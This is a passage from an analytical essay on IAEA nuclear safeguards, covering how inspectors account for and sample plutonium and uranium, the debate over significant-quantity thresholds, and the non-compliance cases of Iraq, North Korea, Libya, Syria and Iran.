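One response is to balance the account more often. A monthly balance at the same plant covers about 667 kilograms of plutonium, and 1 per cent of that is 6.7 kilograms, slightly less than a significant quantity, so a large theft in a single month becomes easier to detect. But the operator cannot empty and clean the plant every month, so it has to estimate how much plutonium is in the tanks and pipes. Those estimates are usually less certain than ordinary measurements.

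Even the monthly figure is too optimistic if the 1 per cent is a standard deviation, the usual statistical measure of error. Inspectors who accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm would then have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss only if it reached about 22 kilograms on the monthly balance, or about 260 kilograms on the yearly one.

Someone could also divert a little material each month. If the monthly measurement errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the uncertainty over a year falls to about 23 kilograms. But if they all come from one badly calibrated instrument, they add up to the full 80 kilograms. Frequent accounting therefore helps most against a sudden diversion.

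The other response is to watch for the removal itself. Inspectors can put cameras and radiation detectors on the routes by which plutonium might leave, and sensors in the tanks to detect liquid moving when it should not. In June 2026 the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026) described two measures in Japan. The IAEA and the Japanese authorities jointly run a laboratory at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, so samples don't have to travel to Austria for analysis. For a neighbouring plant that will make plutonium fuel, the agency has developed instruments that measure material and send the data without an inspector present.

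None of this removes the uncertainty in the account, but a thief must also get past the monitoring. Cochran's one-month figure rests on the accounts alone, so it overstates how easy diversion would be at a closely monitored plant. Nobody outside the IAEA can say by how much, because the chance of detection depends on equipment and procedures that the agency keeps confidential.

### Seals, cameras and a sample of the items

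After inspectors measure a container of plutonium, they seal it, and sometimes point a camera at the store, so that they don't have to measure it again at every visit. The seal shows whether anyone has opened the container, though it does not stop them from doing so. If the seal is intact and the camera has recorded nothing unusual, inspectors can rely on the earlier measurement. They may have to measure the plutonium again if the seal is broken or the camera has lost power.

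Inspectors also measure a random selection of items, because measuring everything would take too long. A standard formula gives the number they need to check:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items in the store, d is the number a thief would have to empty or replace to obtain a significant quantity, and β is the inspectors' accepted risk of missing the theft. Each of these d items has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the selection. The probability that all d escape is roughly (1 − n/N)^d, and setting this equal to β gives the formula.

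Imagine a store with 200 cans, each holding 0.8 kilograms of plutonium. A thief who wants 8 kilograms must empty ten cans. If inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, β is 0.1 and the calculation is:

n = 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/10)) = 200 × 0.2057 ≈ 41.1

They must round up to 42 cans, about a fifth of the store, although the formula is approximate and an exact calculation gives 41. If a 50 per cent chance were acceptable, 14 would be enough.

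The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise an emptied can when they test it. A thief could instead take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 100 cans. Inspectors would then need to check only five cans, but with instruments precise enough to detect a 10 per cent shortage. In practice, they test many items quickly for large shortages and a few items carefully for small ones.

A state could also hide a diversion by filling the cans with something that looks similar, falsifying shipping records or borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection. Inspectors counter borrowing by visiting several plants at the same time or arriving at short notice. If routine inspections don't give the IAEA enough information, a comprehensive agreement lets it ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it has hardly ever done so.

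### Are the thresholds too high?

Critics have long argued that a competent government needs much less than 8 kilograms of plutonium for a bomb. Cochran wants the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium cut to about an eighth of their current values. His organisation estimates that a state with moderate skill could get an explosion as large as the one at Hiroshima or Nagasaki from about 3.5 kilograms of plutonium, and that a highly skilled one could get a much smaller explosion from 1 kilogram. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms because it makes different assumptions about the adversary.

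The IAEA's glossary answers part of this criticism. A significant quantity is a planning figure for inspections and allows for unavoidable losses in manufacturing. The agency warns against confusing it with a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. Moore agrees that people are wrong to call a significant quantity the minimum needed for a weapon.

This reply does not fully answer the criticism. If a capable state can make a weapon with 4 kilograms, the possibility of making one cannot be excluded at that amount either, so the IAEA's own definition seems to require a lower number. The present figure is easier to defend on practical grounds. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium threshold would require inspections about twice as often, which governments would have to pay for.

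For an imaginary store of 200 cans, the last column gives the chance that the original 42 checks would reveal a smaller theft.

| Plutonium taken | Cans emptied | Checks needed for a 90% chance | Chance of detection with 42 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 10 | 42 | 91% |
| 4 kg | 5 | 74 | 70% |
| 1 kg | 2 | 137 | 38% |

Inspectors are still fairly likely to detect a theft below the threshold, so the high threshold does not let a state take smaller amounts without risk. But a 30 per cent chance of taking 4 kilograms undetected might tempt a determined government. Lowering the threshold would help most in stores like this one, where more checks make detection more certain. It would do little at a large reprocessing plant, where the accounts are not precise enough to detect the loss of even 8 kilograms.

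Cochran also criticises the timeliness goals. He estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, so he accepts the IAEA's figure of seven to ten days for turning metal into weapon parts. But he finds it puzzling that the agency's goal is to detect diversion of the same material within a month. Even prompt detection would leave too little time to respond, because the agency's staff must write a report, the Board must meet, and governments must then agree on what to do. He adds that inspections were less frequent than the goals required because money was limited and member states resisted.

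This objection is harder to answer than the one about quantities, because no inspection schedule can solve the problem. If a state already has separated plutonium and a finished bomb design, safeguards can give other governments a few days' warning at best. Most states are much further from a weapon, and for them, detecting a diversion within a month or even a year may be early enough. Cochran's point is therefore strongest as an argument against letting states accumulate separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, however well inspectors track these materials.

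### Looking for what a state has not declared

Until the 1990s, inspectors mainly checked whether a state's declarations were correct. A government could keep accurate accounts for its declared plants while building a secret one elsewhere. After Iraq did roughly this, the IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997.

Besides its nuclear material, a state that accepts the protocol must declare to the IAEA its uranium mines, research related to the fuel cycle, manufacture of parts such as centrifuge rotors, and exports of specialised equipment. It must also describe every building on a nuclear site, including those with no declared nuclear use.

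Under what the protocol calls "complementary access", inspectors can then visit places that an ordinary agreement does not cover. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site for another purpose. The state can still protect commercial secrets. The agency must have some idea where to look, and outside the declared sites it usually has to explain what it wants to resolve.

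Inspectors take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with small cloths, and laboratories analyse the microscopic particles that stick to them. A plant declared to enrich uranium to 5 per cent should not have particles enriched to 60 per cent on its walls. Marvin Miller, a physicist whom Cochran quotes, thought this technique had dramatically improved the detection of illicit production since 1995.

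The particles reveal a forbidden level of enrichment, but they do not show how much uranium the plant has processed. Miller pointed out that an operator could understate the plant's capacity, bring in undeclared uranium after the monthly inspection and make extra reactor fuel. The particles would look normal, but a secret plant could then enrich this fuel further. That plant could be much smaller than one that started from natural uranium.

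A secret centrifuge plant would be hard to find. Miller estimates that one able to make 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year would fit into about 500 square metres and use less than 100 kilowatts of electricity. These figures support Kemp's doubts about detecting secret centrifuges. The plant would also leak very little, because the machines work under vacuum and a crack mostly lets air in. In satellite photographs, the building would look like any other workshop.

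The IAEA combines satellite images with trade data, scientific publications, news reports and intelligence from governments. Analysts look for inconsistencies, such as a country that buys chemicals for enrichment but has declared no enrichment plant. This work depends more on judgement than nuclear material accounting does, and analysts can raise false suspicions or miss real programmes.

### From checking plants to checking states

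Inspectors used to apply much the same checks to every plant of a given type, whatever country it was in. Under the "state-level concept", which the IAEA introduced in 2004, they plan their work for each country as a whole. Analysts list the plausible ways the country could obtain one significant quantity of weapon-usable metal. For example, it might take used fuel from a declared reactor, reprocess it secretly at a declared plant and turn the plutonium into metal at a hidden workshop.

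The analysts then estimate how long each route would take. They class routes of up to two years as near-term, two to five years as medium-term and more than five years as long-term. The agency does more inspections to cover short routes and those that use the most sensitive material or plants. By June 2025 it had applied a refined version of this method to 45 states. The IAEA says the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them.

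This makes sense technically, since a country with a reprocessing plant is closer to a bomb than one with a small research reactor. It also means that countries with similar agreements get different treatment, which can look like discrimination. The IAEA replies that it considers only technical capabilities and other factual matters, never a government's intentions. That is mostly persuasive, but its list of relevant factors includes how well a state cooperates with inspectors, and people with the same facts may disagree about that.

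### What the yearly conclusions mean

The IAEA's strongest finding is the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities. To reach it, the agency must find no sign of diversion, of secret production at declared plants, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The agency can draw this conclusion only for a state with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. For other states with comprehensive agreements, it can usually conclude only that the declared material remained in peaceful activities.

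The IAEA's results for 2024 show how much the wording varies.

| Situation of the state | States, 2024 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation under way | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
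| Old small quantities protocol | 15 | None |
| Item-specific agreement | 3 | Items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary-offer agreement | 5 | Material in selected plants remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreement allows |

Three other NPT members had no safeguards agreement in force, and the IAEA drew no conclusion about them. Two of them, Guinea and Somalia, brought agreements into force in 2026.

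For 2025 the IAEA again drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had the Additional Protocol, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026). The agency did not draw this conclusion for Ukraine because inspectors could not verify some of its material under wartime conditions, though they found nothing to suggest proliferation. It could not draw any conclusion about material at several Iranian plants. By June 2026 it had been unable to check Iran's highly enriched uranium for nearly a year. The IAEA Board resolution *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) calls this verification "long overdue according to standard safeguards practice".

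The broader conclusion means that inspectors found no sign of cheating, not that they proved there was none. Bytchkov and Carlson's *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* describes the underlying assumption that a state breaking its obligations will leave physical traces or inconsistencies in the available information, and that inspectors should be able to detect them. This assumption probably holds for a reactor or a large reprocessing plant, but is much less certain for a small centrifuge plant.

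No state is known to have run a secret weapons programme while receiving the IAEA's broader conclusion. This is encouraging, although the states that accept the most intrusive inspections probably have the least to hide. At the end of 2025, 138 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol. Brazil, which enriches uranium and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, was not among them.

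### Fuel for submarines

Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model comprehensive agreement sets the conditions for withdrawing nuclear material from safeguards to power a warship. The state must declare that it has not promised to use this material only for peaceful purposes, and that it will not make weapons from it. It must then agree with the IAEA on how long, or in what circumstances, safeguards will not apply. The Board receives a report on the arrangement.

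No state has used this exemption. Australia would be the first, under AUKUS, its 2021 security partnership with Britain and the United States. The partners plan to supply submarine reactors that run on weapon-grade uranium, and each reactor will probably contain enough for several bombs. In June 2026 the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna (2026) told the Board that consultations on the arrangement were continuing.

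Australia is an easy case in some respects. The reactors are to arrive sealed, with enough fuel for the submarine's life, and Australia has said it will not enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel for the programme. Removing the uranium would mean cutting open a reactor and treating the fuel chemically, and the submarine would be noticeably out of service. But inspectors cannot simply measure the fuel, because its design is a military secret, and they cannot visit a submarine on patrol. They would probably have to rely on checking seals, monitoring the submarines' movements and looking for plants that could process the fuel.

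China objects that the project transfers weapon-grade material to a state that has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and wants all IAEA members to negotiate the terms. Australia replies that the safeguards agreement provides for naval reactors and authorizes the agency to work out the details. Australia has the better legal argument, because governments deliberately wrote the exemption into the model agreement.

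The more serious worry is the precedent for states that make their own naval fuel, which could ask the IAEA to suspend safeguards much earlier, perhaps while the uranium is still at the enrichment or fuel plant. Paragraph 14 suspends safeguards only while the material is in the exempted activity, but does not specify when that activity begins. A strict agreement with Australia could set a standard for Brazil and South Korea, while a loose one would give a future proliferator a lawful reason to keep highly enriched uranium away from inspectors.

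### Workload and money

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, bought more than 2,800 satellite images and checked more than 24,000 seals. Madden (2026) reports in *Viewpoint* that safeguards applied in 192 states by July 2026.

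The number of field verifications was slightly lower than in 2024, when it exceeded 3,000, although the amount of material under safeguards has been growing. A lower number is not necessarily bad, because cameras that send their pictures to Vienna can replace some visits, and the state-level concept allows fewer inspections in countries that cause little concern. But part of the fall may reflect the loss of access to plants in Iran.

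*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* gives the IAEA a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, and total resources of €759 million including other funds. Safeguards usually take a little over a third of the regular budget, which would be about €160 million. The regular budget is about the same in nominal terms as in 2025, so inflation reduces what the agency can buy.

New types of reactor will add to the work. Some will use liquid fuel or thousands of small fuel balls, which inspectors cannot count like ordinary fuel assemblies. The IAEA encourages designers to plan for cameras, seals and measuring points from the start, because adding them to a finished plant costs more. Madden notes that early planning also reduces the burden on the operator. Massimo Aparo, who heads the safeguards department, described its working conditions in 2026 as more complex, technologically demanding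 and financially strained than ever before.

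## What happens to a state that breaks the rules?

The IAEA can report a state that breaks its safeguards agreement, but it cannot make the state stop. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or force if no permanent member vetoes them. When the Council does not act, other governments decide for themselves whether to cut off trade, negotiate, sabotage the programme or bomb it.

### From the inspector to the Security Council

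Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute sets out the legal path.

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General.
2. The Director General passes the report to the 35-member Board of Governors.
3. The Board votes on whether the state has failed to comply. If it has, the Board calls on it to put matters right "forthwith".
4. The Board reports the case to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.
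5. The Security Council decides what to do, if anything. A resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto.

Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board may report a state if inspectors cannot confirm that all its nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains that the negotiators chose this standard because they doubted that inspectors could ever prove diversion. He thinks the Board should ask whether diversion is more likely than not, after giving the state a fair chance to explain. Refusing to cooperate with inspectors can be enough to justify a finding.

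Neither the Statute nor the agreements define non-compliance. By 2022 the Board had reported six states: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. It did not find South Korea non-compliant in 2004, or Egypt soon afterwards, although both had failed to declare nuclear material and experiments. Carlson attributes those failures to poor training and weak regulators. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former deputy head of the IAEA, argues in *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* that Iran exploited such inconsistencies. The Board had reason to be lenient with South Korea, which disclosed its small experiments itself, but without agreed criteria any accused state can complain of double standards.

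*Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015) finds that none of the cases followed the procedure in the Statute. Since 2003 the agency's staff have not felt bound to use the word "non-compliance" in their reports, which leaves that judgement to the governments on the Board. Findlay approves, because this protects the inspectors' reputation for neutrality, but it also allows governments to delay. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but put off its report to the Security Council (UK government, 2025). It did not request the report until September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions (Al-Monitor, 2026).

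### Why the IAEA cannot punish

The IAEA's Statute sets few penalties, and they suit the agency its founders expected, which would supply much of the world's nuclear material. The Board can suspend assistance and ask for the return of equipment and material. The General Conference of all members can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. These penalties barely affect a government that gets little from the IAEA. When the Board suspended most of its aid to North Korea in June 1994, North Korea left the agency three days later.

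In a study for the Carnegie Endowment and Harvard's Belfer Center, Goldschmidt proposed a way to limit the effect of the Security Council veto. The Council would adopt a general resolution in advance, giving inspectors wider powers in any state that the Board found in non-compliance. Governments might accept such a rule more easily before they knew which ally it would affect. But a permanent member with a vulnerable ally might still refuse, and the Council has never adopted such a resolution.

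Governments that act alone can ban trade with the offender or freeze its assets, and the United States can also cut foreign banks off from its financial system for dealing with the offender. Governments can offer fuel, money or diplomatic recognition in return for a halt to the nuclear work. They can also use sabotage. In April 1979 a bomb damaged reactor parts awaiting shipment from France to Iraq, and most historians blame Israeli agents.

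In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad. International law generally permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The Council unanimously condemned the raid but imposed no penalty on Israel.

### Iraq: a secret programme beside the declared one

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha. After the 1981 raid, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in undeclared buildings at the same centre. Its scientists used centrifuges and electromagnetic separation, a method from the Manhattan Project that other countries had abandoned as inefficient and that few foreign analysts were looking for.

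Iraq's nuclear programme came to light because Iraq lost a war over Kuwait. After an American-led coalition drove it out in early 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to surrender its weapon-usable nuclear material and let inspectors go wherever they needed. A defector described the electromagnetic enrichment equipment, and in June inspectors photographed lorries carrying it away from a military base while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment work in July, about nine years after starting it, and the IAEA's Board then made its first finding of non-compliance.

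Inspectors spent the following years destroying plants and removing highly enriched uranium, using powers that no ordinary safeguards agreement gives them. Even so, Iraq did not admit until 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled to Jordan, that it had begun a crash effort in 1990 to build a bomb from the safeguarded fuel of its research reactors.

That history of lying made it hard for Iraq to convince anyone later that it had ended its nuclear programme. Inspectors left in 1998 and returned in November 2002. By March 2003 they had reported finding no evidence of a revived programme, but the United States and Britain invaded that month, citing weapons of mass destruction. American search teams later concluded that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme after 1991.

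### North Korea: early detection without a remedy

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single experiment in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in its reprocessing plant and took samples of the plutonium and the waste.

One isotope of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated several rounds of reprocessing over about three years, and the declared plutonium did not match the waste. North Korea had evidently made more plutonium than it admitted, but inspectors could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

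American satellite photographs showed two places that looked like hidden waste stores. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April and reported the case to the Security Council. China opposed sanctions, so the Council only called on North Korea to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

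Negotiation achieved more, at least for a time. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring. In return, the United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapon material. The freeze lasted eight years, and North Korea never finished two much larger reactors that could have produced plutonium for many more bombs. But it secretly pursued uranium enrichment during the freeze.

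The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of working on enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it would leave the treaty the next day, because it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993. The Board reported the case to the Security Council again. The Council imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test. North Korea had carried out five more by September 2017.

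Russia and China voted for those sanctions and for several tougher rounds, but vetoed a further round in 2022. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that investigated violations. By August 2026 the Council had not agreed on that year's chair for its North Korea sanctions committee, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and relies on satellite images and published material, including photographs in state media. It used these to identify a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, the main nuclear site, with room for up to 28 cascades (groups of connected centrifuges). Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* adds that an annex to another plant, at Kangson, apparently began operating in January 2026. In November the IAEA's Director General,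 Rafael Grossi, told the Board that a new extension to the original Yongbyon plant looked complete from the outside, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).

Even before that extension, North Korea's plants could make about 375 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, according to an estimate by the research group VERTIC in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). That is about 14 significant quantities. Nobody outside the country knows how much the plants actually produce.

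North Korea says the IAEA has "no legal right" to interfere with a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT. This defence is weak even if North Korea's withdrawal was valid, because the Security Council's resolutions bind it as a UN member.

### Libya: a deal before the bomb

British and American intelligence officers, not the IAEA, discovered Libya's weapons programme, largely by penetrating the Khan network. Libya had been hiding nuclear work from inspectors since the early 1980s.

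Libyan officials approached Britain in March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, and secret talks with Britain and the United States followed. In October the Western governments intercepted the shipment of centrifuge parts from Malaysia, which made denial difficult. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Within weeks American aircraft were carrying away the most sensitive equipment and documents. The Board found Libya in non-compliance in March 2004, but praised its cooperation and reported the case to the Security Council only for information.

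President George W. Bush's supporters credited the invasion of Iraq with frightening Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, into disarming. Others point out that Libya had wanted relief from sanctions for years and had offered in secret talks in 1999 to give up its chemical weapons. The timing fits both explanations. Libya also had little to lose, since its programme was not working and many of its centrifuge parts were still in their crates. In return for disarmament, the United States lifted most of its trade sanctions in 2004.

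### Syria: the reactor and its missing fuel

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria. Syria denied that it was a reactor, cleared away the ruins and put up another building. The United States did not share its intelligence with the IAEA until April 2008. Inspectors visited the site once, in June 2008, and found uranium particles that did not match Syria's declared stocks. In June 2011 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to six, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and the Security Council took no action.

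The case stayed open until after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. On 17 July 2026 the new government told the IAEA about an undeclared site that held nuclear material. Grossi visited in August and agreed with the government on practical steps, including inspections of the material and further excavation at Deir ez-Zor (Hadawe, 2026, *Syria, IAEA agree on steps to resolve outstanding safeguards issues*). Grossi later said that inspectors had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material.

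They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Of this, 55 tonnes were fuel rods and the rest scrap and waste, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. The rods were roughly enough to fill a reactor like North Korea's at Yongbyon, which the Syrian one resembled, according to EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026). The IAEA also confirmed that Syria had built a plant to make the fuel. Another location was for "planned reprocessing activities", according to ABC News' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* (2026).

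Grossi said the reactor's design was very efficient for producing weapon material, but added that "intentions cannot be judged". A plan to reprocess the fuel makes a peaceful purpose even less likely, since Syria had no power reactors that could have used the plutonium.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board resolved by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*. The uranium is now under safeguards and will stay in Syria. The European Union has urged Syria to adopt an Additional Protocol.

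The air strike stopped the reactor but left the fuel outside safeguards for 19 years. The strike also made the facts harder to establish, since inspectors arrived only after Syria had cleared the site. The fuel was natural uranium, so it was not an immediate danger, but a government with another secret reactor, or a buyer who had one, could have used it to make plutonium.

### How the cases compare

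| | Iraq | North Korea | Libya | Syria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the breach came to light | Defeat in war, a defector and inspectors with special powers | IAEA samples, then American satellite photographs | Foreign intelligence, then Libya's admission | Foreign intelligence |
| Time from first secret work to detection | About 9 years | About 3 years | About 20 years | About 6 years |
| Main response | Disarmament under Security Council orders | Negotiation, then sanctions | Secret talks and an end to sanctions | Israeli air strike |
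| Result | Programme ended in 1991 | About 60 warheads by 2026 | Programme ended in 2003–04 | Reactor destroyed in 2007, fuel under safeguards in 2026 |

The times for Libya and Syria are approximate because they depend on when the work began and when foreign intelligence services first became certain of it.

Ordinary inspection exposed the breach only in North Korea, the only one of the four states that went on to build nuclear weapons. Inspectors found it because North Korea had declared the reprocessing plant and let them take samples there. In the other three countries, the important work was in places inspectors did not know about or could not enter. None of the four had an Additional Protocol in force at the time, so their record is a poor guide to how well inspectors would do in a country that has one.

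The outcome depended more on the balance of power than on how quickly the violation was detected. North Korea could shell Seoul, and China shielded it from the harshest sanctions. Iraq had just lost a war, Libya wanted to trade with the West, and Syria chose not to retaliate against Israel. Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they give little support to the idea that early detection is enough to stop a violation.

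### Do Libya and Ukraine show that disarming is a mistake?

In March 2011, just over seven years after Gaddafi gave up his weapons programme, Western aircraft began bombing his forces. The Security Council had authorised force to protect civilians during an uprising. NATO took over the campaign, and rebels killed Gaddafi in October. North Korea's foreign ministry said that the West had talked Libya into disarming in order to attack it. When John Bolton, the US national security adviser, held up Libya as a model for North Korea in 2018, the North Korean government reacted furiously.

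Libya, however, had no bomb to give up. After more than three decades of trying, it did not even have a working enrichment plant, and it might well still have had no weapon by 2011 if it had carried on. A bomb would also have been of little use against an uprising at home, although it might have kept NATO out. Libya's fate may have made North Korea less willing to give up its nuclear weapons, but it cannot explain why North Korea built them, since North Korea had tested one five years earlier.

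When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left about 1,900 strategic warheads in Ukraine, as well as thousands of shorter-range weapons that Russia removed by May 1992. In December 1994 Ukraine joined the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state. In the Budapest Memorandum, signed the same day, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

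Many Ukrainians now regard giving up the warheads as a mistake. The usual reply is that Ukraine never had a usable deterrent, because Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine had physical custody of the weapons and a large missile industry, so its engineers might eventually have bypassed the locks or reused the material. But it had no factory for making or maintaining warheads, and its economy was collapsing. Russia and the United States would both have opposed the work, and Russia might have attacked to prevent it.

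This reply explains why Ukraine's choice was reasonable in 1994, but the promises it received have still lost their value. The Budapest Memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. It committed the signatories to seek help from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, only if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons. A government that disarms in future will probably demand more, such as a formal alliance or foreign troops on its territory, which few countries are willing to offer.

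South Africa, Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up nuclear weapons, and no one has invaded them since. This is weak evidence that disarming is safe, because none of them faced a threat like the one Ukraine faced.

What happened to Libya and Ukraine gives a state that already has nuclear weapons a reason to keep them. A state without them faces a different choice, because it would have to get through the years before its first bomb was ready. Israel attacked both Iraq and Syria at that stage.

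## What does Iran show about the system's limits?

Since 2002, other governments have responded to Iran's nuclear programme with inspections, UN sanctions, a negotiated deal and two bombing campaigns. As far as anyone outside the country knows, Iran has not built a bomb. But it had accumulated enough highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs, and since June 2025 the IAEA has not been able to check what happened to that uranium.

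### From a hidden plant to UN sanctions

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The Natanz site was a large centrifuge plant. Building it in secret was not clearly illegal, because Iran still followed the old rule that let a state declare a new plant late in its construction. But Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by importing uranium from China in 1991 without declaring it and using some of it to test centrifuges.

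Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran in October 2003 to suspend enrichment and accept the Additional Protocol. The arrangement broke down in August 2005, when Iran resumed turning uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance that September and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006.

Russia and China voted for the 2006 referral, and the UN Security Council then ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. Iran refused, and the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. Iran went on to install thousands of centrifuges. In 2009 it admitted to building a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, which Western intelligence agencies had already found.

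In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003. It found no credible sign of such work after 2009.

### What the 2015 deal limited

American and European restrictions on Iran's banks and oil sales did more economic damage than the UN sanctions, and helped bring Iran to serious talks. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The table compares those limits with the state of the programme in June 2025, using stockpile figures from an IAEA report of June 2026.

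| | Limit under the deal | Position in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 3.67%, for 15 years | 60% |
| Total enriched uranium | About 203 kg, for 15 years | 9,874.9 kg |
| Enrichment at Fordow | None, for 15 years | Up to 60% |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type, for 10 years | Many more, including advanced types |
| IAEA monitoring of centrifuge workshops | Continuous, for 20 years | None since February 2021 |
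| Additional Protocol | Applied provisionally | Not applied since February 2021 |

American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year under these limits to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, it would have needed two or three months.

The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. According to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' briefing book, the earlier resolutions on Iran would lapse once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken its first steps. Resolution 2231 would expire in October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption.

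The resolution also contained a way around the veto, known as "snapback". If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran. Snapback is close to the advance resolution that Pierre Goldschmidt proposed for all violators, but governments accepted it only for Iran, as part of a bargain.

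### How Iran reached 60 per cent

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected that the main restrictions would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year and then exceeded them in stages. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and that April it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

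The complaint about expiry was partly justified, because the limit on centrifuges would have ended in early 2026. But the limits on enrichment and on Iran's uranium stockpile would have lasted until 2031, and Iran broke them only after the United States left the deal. The withdrawal removed Iran's main reason for complying, though Iran might have broken the deal anyway.

Enriching natural uranium to 60 per cent takes about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach weapon grade, by the usual measure of enrichment effort. In March 2026 the EU told the IAEA Board that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to that level had "no credible civilian justification". But the NPT sets no limit on enrichment, and the Security Council's orders to stop enriching were not in force between January 2016 and September 2025. Iran therefore produced most of this material at declared plants, where inspectors regularly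 measured it.

The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this, and the agency estimated the other 8 from Iran's reports and the plants' operating records. A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so the sum is:

440.9 kg × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235

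264.5 kg ÷ 25 kg = 10.6 significant quantities

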